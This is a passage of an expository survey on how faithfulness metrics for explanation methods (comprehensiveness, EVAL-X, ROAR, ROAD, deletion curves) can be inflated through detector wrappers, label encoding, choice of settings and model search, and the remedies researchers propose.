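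The training data for the detector are easy to produce. Hsia and colleagues ran the explainer on every training text and saved the whole text, the highlighted words and the remainder, each labelled with its case. They trained a separate detector for every pairing of a model with an explainer. The wrapper then acts on the detector's answer:

- If the input is a whole text, the original model handles it as usual.
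- If the input is the highlighted words from a positive review, the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 1.
- If the input is a positive review without its highlighted words, the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 0.

Negative reviews get the same treatment with the labels swapped.

In the running example, the model's confidence on the whole review is 0.90. With the wrapper in place and the detector correct, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, up from 0.50. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, down from 0.05. These are the best possible scores, because comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's confidence on the whole text, c, and sufficiency can't fall below c − 1. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the target of Zhou and Shah's beam search, rises from 0.45 to its maximum of 1.00. The highlighted words are still "warm" and "beautifully". If the explainer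 had highlighted "a" and "if" instead, a detector trained on its output could have produced the same scores.

Hsia and colleagues tried the wrapper on five of the ERASER datasets, using the top 10 per cent of words as the explanation. The table shows two of them, Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages). The sufficiency scores have the opposite sign from the paper's, so lower is better.

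| Dataset and explainer | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
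| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| BoolQ, random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Comprehensiveness rose much more than sufficiency improved because it had more room to improve. On Movies, the original model was still 77.7 per cent confident, on average, after the highlighted words were removed.

The detector's accuracy ranged from 77.5 to 99.8 per cent depending on the dataset and the explainer, but it recognised 99 per cent of whole texts, which are the only inputs that matter in normal use. The model's task performance stayed the same on Movies and BoolQ and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other datasets.

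Hsia and colleagues conclude that the explanations also stay the same most of the time. This is clearest for attention, which comes from a single pass over the whole text. The 99 per cent figure doesn't cover running LIME on the wrapped model. There, the detector might misclassify some of LIME's altered copies of the text as test fragments, and the highlights might change.

On BoolQ, wrapped random highlighting beat every real unwrapped explainer on both scores. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75, against 0.31 for the best unwrapped explainer, though its sufficiency was worse. Hsia and colleagues report the same result on Movies, but their numbers for random highlighting there are identical to those for BoolQ in both the preprint and the published paper, probably because of a copying error. The model confidences in one of the paper's charts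 imply an unwrapped comprehensiveness of about 0.05 and a sufficiency of about 0.35 on Movies, but the table lists 0.01 and 0.06.

The wrapped model is a different model, and it does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are removed. But people who ask for an explanation want to know how the model gets from a real review to its verdict, and the same network as before still produces that verdict. The added component raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without influencing the verdict. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the trick depends on telling fragments from whole texts, and that it might fail for an explainer whose deletions leave normal-looking text.

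### Signalling the answer through the selection

A score can also rise because the explainer passes the label to the model that does the scoring. This is called label encoding, and it can happen when developers train an explainer and a classifier together. One network, the selector, receives the whole input and picks a few features. Another, the predictor, receives only those features and predicts the label. The design is fast, since explaining a new input takes one pass through the selector. It also seems to guarantee faithful explanations, because the predictor can use only the selected features.

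Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how the guarantee fails in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained L2X, a published method of this type, on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and allowed it one pixel per image. The predictor still named the correct digit 96.0 per cent of the time. One pixel carries very little information about which digit someone wrote, but the selector had the whole image, so it could work out the digit and then choose a pixel in a location that the predictor had learned to associate with that digit. If the selector always picks one corner for a 3 and another for a 7, the predictor can tell them apart from the pixel's location alone. A person looking at the chosen pixel learns nothing about why the image is a 3. Prose explanations of a network's internal activity can fail in a related way, by including false details that help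 a second network reconstruct that activity.

Nobody programs this code into the networks. It follows from the training objective, which in the general form of these methods is to maximise the average of:

log(probability the predictor gives the correct label) − λ × (number of selected features)

The setting λ controls how strongly the objective favours short explanations. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The length penalty is meant to make explanations readable, but it also pushes the networks to encode the label in their choice of feature.

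Joint training can also hide a feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, an image of the heart is the best guide, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. When a selector shows the heart image in the first case and the X-ray in the second, the predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image. The selector can then leave troponin out, and the reader never learns that it mattered. In simulated data with such a deciding feature, L2X included that feature in 24 to 62 per cent of explanations, depending on the dataset. INVASE, another jointly trained method, included it in 38 to 47 per cent.

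### An evaluator that can't learn the code

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X. It uses a separate evaluator network, trained on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. Since the hiding is random, it carries no information about the label, and the evaluator has no code to learn. After training, the evaluator receives the features that an explainer selected, and its accuracy on them is the score. An explainer that relies on a private code should do much worse with this evaluator than with its own predictor, and on MNIST that is what happened:

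| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X did about as well as guessing among ten digits. BASE-X, a jointly trained method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, signalled some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. REAL-X, their proposed replacement, trains its selector against a predictor that has learned from randomly hidden features. This objective closely matches the EVAL-X score, so part of REAL-X's lead comes from being trained for nearly what the score measures. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' explanations of chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They placed REAL-X first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. This is stronger evidence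 that its explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

The evaluator is also somewhat unreliable on inputs unlike those it was trained on. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if a coin flip decides whether each one is shown, nearly every training image shows between 350 and 434 of them. An image with one visible pixel is therefore out-of-distribution for the evaluator. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with separate models trained on each subset of features and found similar results, which makes this less of a worry, at least in the settings they tried.

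Hsia and colleagues then tried to beat EVAL-X. They counted an explainer as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points below the original model's. Their explainer uses only the model's verdict and a table of word counts. It picks the words in the review that are most typical of the verdict, based on how often each word appears in training reviews with that label compared with the others. In the running example, it would probably highlight "warm" and "beautifully" for a positive verdict, and "little" and "long" for a negative one.

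With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right on 83.7 per cent of the Movies reviews, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original model, so the explainer went undetected. With 100 words, the two accuracies were nearly equal. With one word, the evaluator's accuracy was only 61.5 per cent, so EVAL-X does detect this explainer when it can highlight very few words.

A person with access to the evaluator can do better by trying the words of the review one at a time until the evaluator returns the desired label, and then highlighting only that word. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access, by training four imitation evaluators on the same data and letting them vote. This version stayed within the ten-point limit at 50 words or more.

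Unlike L2X, the word-count explainer highlights words that are evidence for the label, and a reader could see that "warm" suggests a good review. But it would highlight the same words for any model that gave the same verdict, including one that looked only at the length of the review. A high EVAL-X score is therefore evidence that the highlighted words predict the label, but it doesn't show whether the model used them.

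### A definition of encoding

Neither of these groups had a general definition of encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. An explanation tells the reader which features the explainer selected and what values those features have. It encodes if the fact of the selection carries information about the label beyond the values. Write v for the selected set of features, a for their values and y for the label. An explainer encodes if, for some explanations that it actually produces:

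P(y | features v have values a, and the explainer selected v) ≠ P(y | features v have values a)

One of their constructions uses three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose an explainer shows only a when c is 1, and only b when c is 0. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.70, because the label depends on a only half the time. Someone who also knows that the explainer chose to show a can infer that c is 1, and should give it 0.90. The extra 0.20 comes from the explainer's choice of which input to show rather than from that input's value, which is called encoding.

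EVAL-X can prefer such an explainer to an honest one. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability that a perfect evaluator gives the true label, and higher is better. Working it out for four explainers gives:

| What the explainer shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b matters | Yes | −0.44 |
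| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode, as in the top row. But a sensible limit on length can make even this sound score misleading. If a team limits explanations to one feature for the reader's sake, it rules out the top row, and the best remaining score belongs to the explainer that encodes.

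Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information the selection gives about the label, once the values are known)

The test pictures had four patches, and the colour on the left determined whether the upper or the lower animal on the right set the label. An explainer that showed only the animal that set the label scored −0.41 on EVAL-X. This was better than the −0.61 scored by an explainer that always showed the lower animal, whose choice of patch therefore gave away nothing about the label. With α set to 20, STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving the first explainer −0.87 and the second −0.61.

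Puli and colleagues also prove that for any encoding explanation and any honest one, a large enough α gives the honest one the higher score. The α needed may differ from pair to pair, so the proof doesn't show that 20 or any other fixed value is always large enough. The penalty also has to be estimated with trained networks, and they warn that a large α magnifies the networks' errors and can give an honest explanation a low score.

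Both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can explain either a dataset or a model. When the evaluator learns from the true labels, they measure which features predict the outcome in the world. To explain a particular model, the evaluator has to learn from that model's predictions instead. Puli and colleagues point out that the literature often blends the two.

### Retraining on what is left

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different repair in 2019. If the trouble is that the model has never met inputs with parts missing, an evaluator can train one that has. Their method, remove and retrain or ROAR, goes as follows:

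1. Run the explainer on every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of each image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images. The further it falls, the better the explainer.

Retraining a model without the highlighted words, as ROAR does, deals with out-of-distribution inputs. It would also defeat a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues', because forced confidences in the old model have no effect on a new one. However, the measured accuracy belongs to the new model, and Hsia and colleagues object that this is no longer the model anyone wanted to explain. Suppose a classifier relies only on "great" to classify the earlier review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful. An explanation that highlights "great" is perfectly faithful. But a new classifier trained without that word can learn to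 use "superb" and "beautiful", so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the explanation a bad score.

Retraining also makes label encoding possible again. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole on that side, and the new classifier can get the answer from the hole's position. They also trained a network on only the shapes of the holes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

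They express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the shape of the holes (the mask) and x′ the altered image. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The last is the information the mask would add to the altered image, and it offsets the mask's contribution. When a fixed colour fills the holes, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the mask's contribution.

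This leak lowers an explainer's score in ROAR, because accuracy doesn't fall as it should, but raises the score in a test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and deletes the rest. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that retrained models can wrongly give high scores to explainers that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the removed pixels hard to detect. Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They compared eight explainers in two ways, removing the most important pixels first or the least important first. A good explainer should do well on both. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two rankings of explainers had a correlation of −0.01, so a team could have reversed its conclusions by switching the removal order. With ROAD's fill, the correlation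 was 0.61.

The better fill also made retraining mostly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. With the fixed fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33 and means the score again applies to the original model. The replaced pixels would also be harder for a wrapper to detect, since a network that Rong and colleagues trained to detect them made almost no mistakes with the fixed fill and many more with the new one.

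Two tests can share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove that either measures faithfulness. A team could also tune the choice of fill. ROAD has a narrower use than ROAR because, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, it relies on the properties of images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but averaging the words on either side can't fill the gap in "A ___, beautifully acted film".

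For text, a more practical option is to train the explained model itself on damaged inputs. Hsia and colleagues describe a proposal by Peter Hase and colleagues (2021) to add randomly masked copies of each example to the training data. The model is then used to seeing fragments, and the evaluator can query the same model that people use. But the developer has to decide on this before training, and the resulting model differs somewhat from one trained in the ordinary way. The method can't be applied to a model already in service. If the evaluator tests a copy trained on masked inputs instead, the score describes the copy, which is also a problem with ROAR. Random masks also may not closely match an explainer's choices, since an explainer might delete every emotional word in a review and leave the rest. And a developer who wanted to cheat could still put a wrapper around the finished model.

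### Keeping the important features instead

It is also puzzling that ROAR rates many popular explainers as no better than random deletion. This could mean that the explainers are poor or that the test is. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, blame the test, particularly how it handles negative importance numbers. ROAR removes the features with the highest numbers, so a feature with a large negative number stays in the image, even though it can contain a lot of information about the object.

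A feature can get a negative number even though it supports the right answer. Suppose a classifier shown a kite has equal raw outputs for "kite" and "hawk", so its confidence in each is 0.50. A patch of feathers raises the output for "kite" by 1 and the output for "hawk" by 3. Because the confidences must add up to 1, the confidence in "kite" falls to 0.12. The patch therefore gets a negative number for "kite" and ROAR leaves it in place, so a new classifier trained on the altered images can use it to recognise the bird.

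Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the test. They keep the top-ranked features, delete the rest, retrain, and count high accuracy as a good result. This tests whether the explainer found features that influence the model, while ROAR tests whether it found every feature useful for the task. They also replace full retraining with lighter versions. The lightest, KAFT-C, adjusts only the final layer of the explained model, using 10 per cent of the training data. It runs about 100 times faster than full retraining and changes much less of the model.

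On three small image datasets, with 90 per cent of the features removed, all three explainers in the comparison did worse than random under ROAR. Under the new tests, integrated gradients came first every time, as Cai and colleagues had expected from theory. They take this as support for the tests, but it is weak support. A test is meant to find out which explainers work, and judging it by whether a favoured explainer wins assumes the answer. When they moved to larger models, integrated gradients did barely better than random on Swin-T, an image classifier with a newer design. Cai and colleagues looked for the cause in the explainer and offered two reasonable explanations, but the same result could have counted against the test.

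Keeping features also lets label encoding raise the score again. L2X should do extremely well on a keep-and-retrain test, since Jethani and colleagues have shown that a network can learn to identify digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from the single pixel L2X selects in each image. Adjusting only the final layer probably makes the encoding harder to learn. Cai and colleagues compare only gradient-based explainers, which don't train a selector, so their results don't show whether it does.

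### Deliberate gaming and ordinary tuning

Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper deliberately. It proves that random highlights can get a very high comprehensiveness score, but it doesn't show that teams tuning in good faith get such results. Ordinary tuning of an explainer doesn't change the explained model, so it can't force the model's confidences. At most it can find fragments to which the model already reacts oddly. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in their beam search and found only slight overfitting. But Cai and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Wang (2024) that optimised a removal score and obtained deletion orders that changed the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model behaves.

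The evidence that ordinary tuning leads to label encoding is much stronger. L2X and INVASE were serious attempts to produce good explanations, but they encoded labels because doing so optimized their training objective. REAL-X is an even clearer case, since Jethani and colleagues designed it to prevent encoding. Puli and colleagues trained it to select only one feature, or one image patch, on data in which one feature determined which others mattered. It produced encoding explanations for at least 80 per cent of the simulated inputs and for all of the cat and dog images. These datasets were designed to contain such a determining feature, so the experiments show that tuning can lead to encoding under these conditions, but they don't measure how often real data meet them.

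Encoding can also appear when nobody has tuned for a fidelity score. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to classify short texts and list all the words it relied on for each decision. Every text had the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or said to swap them. On more than 70 per cent of the texts, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. For a text with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" movie, it listed only "hollow", or only "resplendent" when the last sentence called for a swap. Each answer looks sensible by itself, but neither shows that the last sentence mattered.

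## Choosing the measurement until the result looks good

The same explanation of the same model can get many different fidelity scores, depending on choices like the one between deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, list four such choices for image classifiers:

- How many pixels to remove at each step. Removing one at a time is slow and can provoke odd reactions from the network, while removing large groups makes the deletion curve coarse.
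- What to put in their place, such as zeros, random noise or a blurred copy of the picture. Zeros are black, so they change nothing in a picture with a black background.
- How to turn the curve into one number. Some researchers take the area under it, and others correlate the model's outputs with the importance of the pixels removed.
- Whether to rescale the importance numbers, since explainers produce them on very different scales.

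Researchers usually copy these settings from earlier papers, but the settings vary between papers. Wickstrøm and colleagues show how much this matters by testing three explainers on a small network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits. They score the explainers by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The two columns differ only in the replacement.

| Explainer | Random noise | Blur |
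|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

The gradient method ranks first and LRP last when the replacement is noise, but LRP ranks first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in the literature, so someone promoting LRP could report only the blur column and cite precedents for it without saying anything false.

### Why the replacement changes the winner

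Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that such reversals can occur even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best deletion scores. If it means adding uniform noise to the feature, the plain gradient method and SmoothGrad get the best scores.

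Take the model f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to zero moves the output by 8, and setting x₂ to zero moves it by 5, so x₁ looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 moves the output by 1 on average for x₁ and by 2.5 for x₂, so x₂ looks more important. Both rankings are correct, but the first describes how much each feature contributes to this output and the second how sensitive the output is to a change in each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar point about infidelity, the squared-error score that AutoXAI uses: each way of changing the input defines a different score, with its own best explanation.

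Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 pictures, using the image classifier ResNet-50. They tried 11 ways of replacing the deleted pixels, including several kinds of noise, average colours and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the explainers depended heavily on which replacement they used. Insertion rankings were much steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score accumulates while the picture still contains enough filler to be far out-of-distribution. An explainer therefore scores well mainly by getting the picture out of that state quickly.

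Good filler for the deleted parts of an image would remove information and still leave a picture that resembles the training data. None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Most weren't even neutral, since the network confidently predicted a class from the filler alone. Realistic filler can restore the information that was deleted. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the deleted background will paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute a separate filler picture for each network that drives the activity just before the last layer to zero. This achieves a better trade-off, but it also gives evaluators a twelfth option to choose from.

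Changing the replacement doesn't always change which method scores best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* compares its own explainer, Ra-NEM, with RISE and integrated gradients on a ConvNeXt classifier, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ra-NEM's score ranged from 0.466 with zeros to 0.261 with blur, but it came first and RISE second with all three replacements. But Ra-NEM was trained on the same three kinds of replacement, which probably helped.

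*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats removal scores as complementary rather than definitive evidence about what a model relies on. That seems right to me, as long as the evaluator reports the settings.

### Two ways to manipulate a comparison

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of settings as an attack on the evaluation, and they define two versions of it. Write F(e, a) for the score of explanation e under settings a, with higher scores better, and A for the settings that researchers in the field would accept. Intra-manipulation improves the score of one explainer:

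choose a from A to maximise F(e, a)

Inter-manipulation improves its position against rivals, whose explanations are e₁, e₂ and so on:

choose a from A to maximise F(e, a) − [F(e₁, a) + F(e₂, a) + …]

The second kind can succeed by making the rivals look worse, even if the favoured explainer's own score also gets worse.

In the experiments, A contained three sizes for the groups of removed pixels, three replacements for those pixels (two kinds of noise, and blur), and a choice of whether to rescale the importance numbers. That makes 18 combinations, although rescaling can't affect the area under the curve unless it changes the order of the pixels. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures), the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, and 100 pictures from ImageNet.

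Intra-manipulation lowered every score by 66 to 82 per cent. LRP's score on MNIST, for example, fell from 25.20 to 7.86 (lower is better). Much of the drop seems to come from using fewer steps. Removing an MNIST digit's 784 pixels 28 at a time takes 28 steps, and removing them 56 at a time takes 14. The published scores appear to add up the height of the curve over all the steps without dividing by the number of steps, so halving the steps roughly halves the score. This can't explain the whole drop, because even if the new setting used only 14 steps, the average height of LRP's curve fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6.

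Inter-manipulation is the more serious problem because all the explainers share the same settings, so a reader would consider the comparison fair. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried to favour each of the three explainers on each of the four datasets. In eight of those twelve cases, the favoured explainer was not already in first place, and the manipulation moved it there in three of those eight. LRP took first place on MNIST. On the X-ray dataset PneumoniaMNIST, where LRP had led, the gradient method and KernelSHAP each took first place when favoured, so any of the three could win. On ImageNet, the gradient method stayed first whichever explainer they favoured.

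With settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP on MNIST, all three scores fell by about half and their order stayed the same, which again suggests that the number of steps changed. A team can't get every ranking it might want from 18 settings, but on some datasets it can change which method ranks first.

### Averaging over the settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose to use every setting in A instead of picking one. Their Mean Resilience Rank, or MRR, ranks the explainers at each setting, starting from 0 for the best, and averages the results:

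MRR = average over all settings of (rank ÷ number of explainers)

With three explainers, first, second and third place count as 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so an explainer that finished in each place equally often would get 0.33. Across all four datasets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient method 0.41. These scores are less striking than either column of the MNIST table, but probably also less misleading. They show LRP and KernelSHAP close to each other and only slightly better than an explainer with no consistent advantage.

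Ranks don't depend on units, so the number of steps can no longer inflate a result. A team also can't hide an unfavourable setting if it is in the set A. But someone still has to choose A, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a bad choice could make manipulation easier. Every setting counts equally, so adding three more kinds of noise would help whichever explainers do well under noise. The ranks also depend on which explainers are compared, and every added option requires more computation.

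An average can also hide how a method scores at particular settings. On ImageNet, the gradient method had the best score at the original setting and at all three settings that inter-manipulation chose, yet its MRR of 0.41 was the worst of the three methods. And averaging preserves any error that all the settings in A share.

### Testing the scores for reliability

Psychologists who measure intelligence or anxiety also lack a true value to compare their tests with, but they can check whether a test gives consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies psychologists' methods to fidelity scores, treating each image as a rater that scores every explainer. If the fidelity score is reliable, different images should rank the explainers in roughly the same order.

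Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and made saliency maps for all 10,000 test images with four explainers. They also included an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. For one score, they replaced up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels with an average or random colour, starting with either the most or the least important. For another, they correlated each pixel's importance with the drop in the network's confidence when that pixel alone changed.

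They measured agreement between images with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha equals 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider anything under 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for removing the 100 most important pixels and replacing them with the average colour. Including the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, raised this value. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 with the average colour and 0.13 with random colours. The correlation score reached only 0.04 with the average colour.

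The overall ranking of explainers can still be meaningful when the rankings for individual images differ widely. The average scores were very precise because they covered 10,000 images, and one explainer might be more faithful on pictures of frogs while another is more faithful on trucks. But a doctor looking at one patient's heat map needs to know whether that map is faithful, and an average over thousands of other images is weak evidence of that.

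The scores were also inconsistent with one another. The correlation score correlated at 0.00 to 0.34 with the score that removed the most important pixels first, depending on the explainer. Even two versions of the removal score that differed only in the replacement colour correlated at 0.57 to 0.77.

Reversing the order of removal reversed the ranking of the explainers. When the most important pixels were removed first, the winner was either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on the colour that replaced them. When the least important were removed first, the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its success must come from the score. It ranks large plain areas lowest, and painting over those with an average colour destroys little of the picture.

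Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and say their results illustrate what can go wrong, not how often it does. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, ran similar checks on ImageNet for a new family of scores that don't remove any part of the image. These scores use four photographs arranged in a square, two from the class in question and two from other classes, and measure where the importance falls. Precision, for instance, is the share of the positive importance that falls on the two photographs of the right class.

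On 10,000 of these mosaics, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across seven scores for ResNet-50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 for a smaller network, VGG-11. These values are higher than those of Tomsett and colleagues, but they don't show that removal scores have become more reliable.

Some mosaics combined two dog breeds that look nearly alike, and the explainers spread their importance fairly evenly over all four photographs. With ResNet-50, alpha was only 0.24 for precision but 0.98 for a score called sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of the importance on the right-class photographs that is positive rather than negative. An explainer that hardly ever gives negative numbers therefore gets a high sensitivity wherever it puts the positive ones. The near-perfect agreement probably reflects how consistently the explainers give few negative numbers, which has nothing to do with faithfulness. Fresz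 and colleagues also note that an explainer could get perfect scores by marking a single pixel.

### The best of twenty settings

A team that keeps the best of many settings gains from luck, as BEE does by keeping the best of eight maps. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. An average over 100 images would have an error of that size if the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of 0.3, because 0.3 ÷ √100 = 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores lies about 1.87 standard deviations above their true mean, on average:

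1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.056

If the true score is 0.500 at every setting, the team will report about 0.556. A rival explainer that is just as good, but that the team measured at only one setting, will look about 0.056 worse. The size of the effect depends on how many settings the team tries:

| Settings tried | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.075 |

Most of the false gain comes from the first few attempts, so a team can mislead itself even without an automated search. In practice the gain is usually smaller than in the table, because the team tests all the settings on the same images and the errors tend to be correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the gain from 20 settings shrinks to 0.056 × √0.5 ≈ 0.040.

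Published differences between methods are often no bigger than the variation between training runs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports a score of 0.607 for Ra-NEM on ResNet-50. Five more training runs with the same settings all scored lower, between 0.581 and 0.602. This doesn't show that anyone selected the best run, since the first of six equivalent runs has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest. All six runs also scored above RISE, at 0.568. But a reader couldn't tell from a single run whether Ra-NEM is better than a method that scored 0.600.

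Choosing the setting on one set of images and reporting its score on another removes the luck. The errors on the new images are unrelated to the ones that made the setting score highest, so in the example the reported score would fall back to about 0.500.

Testing on new images can't correct a biased score, though. Suppose one of the settings scores 0.600 because it fills the gaps with grey and the network reacts strongly to grey patches. It will score about 0.600 on new images too. Similarly, Hsia and colleagues' wrapper can raise the comprehensiveness score on any new review whose fragments its detector recognises. Tomsett and colleagues use terms from psychological testing to make the general point that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

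### Searching for a model with the right explanation

An analyst who can also choose the model can get a favorable explanation without changing the explainer or the measurement. The analyst searches among models with similar accuracy for one whose explanation supports a conclusion they wanted from the start. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Statisticians call a group of models with similar accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

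Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then make identical predictions, but SHAP gives x₁ all the importance in the first, half in the second and none in the third. Each explanation is faithful to its own model. A company that wants to say its decisions don't depend on x₁ can pick the third model and never mention the others.

Sharma and colleagues tried this on 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as a baseline and used SHAP to find its most important feature. Then they ran auto-sklearn, a program that tries many kinds of models and settings, for an hour on each dataset, optimizing only for accuracy. Afterwards, they searched its output for models that were more accurate than the baseline but didn't have the baseline's top feature among their top three.

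About a third of the datasets had no such models, and for a similar share almost every more accurate model qualified. The team could also change the direction of an apparent effect. In data on heart disease, several models that beat the baseline showed a negative effect of height, while others, including the baseline, showed a positive effect or none. An analyst could publish a chart from a model showing the negative effect as evidence that being tall protects the heart.

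Sharma and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which AutoXAI also uses to tune explainers, to search directly for models with high accuracy and low SHAP importance for a chosen feature. They ran the search for 12 hours on the top four features of each dataset, 92 features in total, and compared it with random sampling of models.

They report that the Bayesian search was three times faster on average. Where the Bayesian search got a feature's importance lower, it matched random sampling's best result 3 hours earlier on average. Where random sampling got the importance lower, it matched the Bayesian search's best result about 55 minutes earlier. The threefold figure compares these two leads, not the search times. For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a model accurate enough to defend.

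The directed search found its first usable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those.

The more a dataset's features overlap, the more vulnerable it is. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could move importance from one feature to another when both carried the same information, and the effect weakened as they added noise to the features. If all the features are independent, nobody can shift the importance without changing the model's accuracy. A team can therefore get some warning by checking whether other features carry the same information as the one it cares about.

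To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the data run a similar search and plot a histogram of the resulting explanations. A published explanation far out in a tail is consistent with X-hacking. A reviewer can also compare the analyst's code with the paper's description and with normal practice in the field. Registering the analysis plan beforehand would also help if the plan covers the choice of model and its settings.

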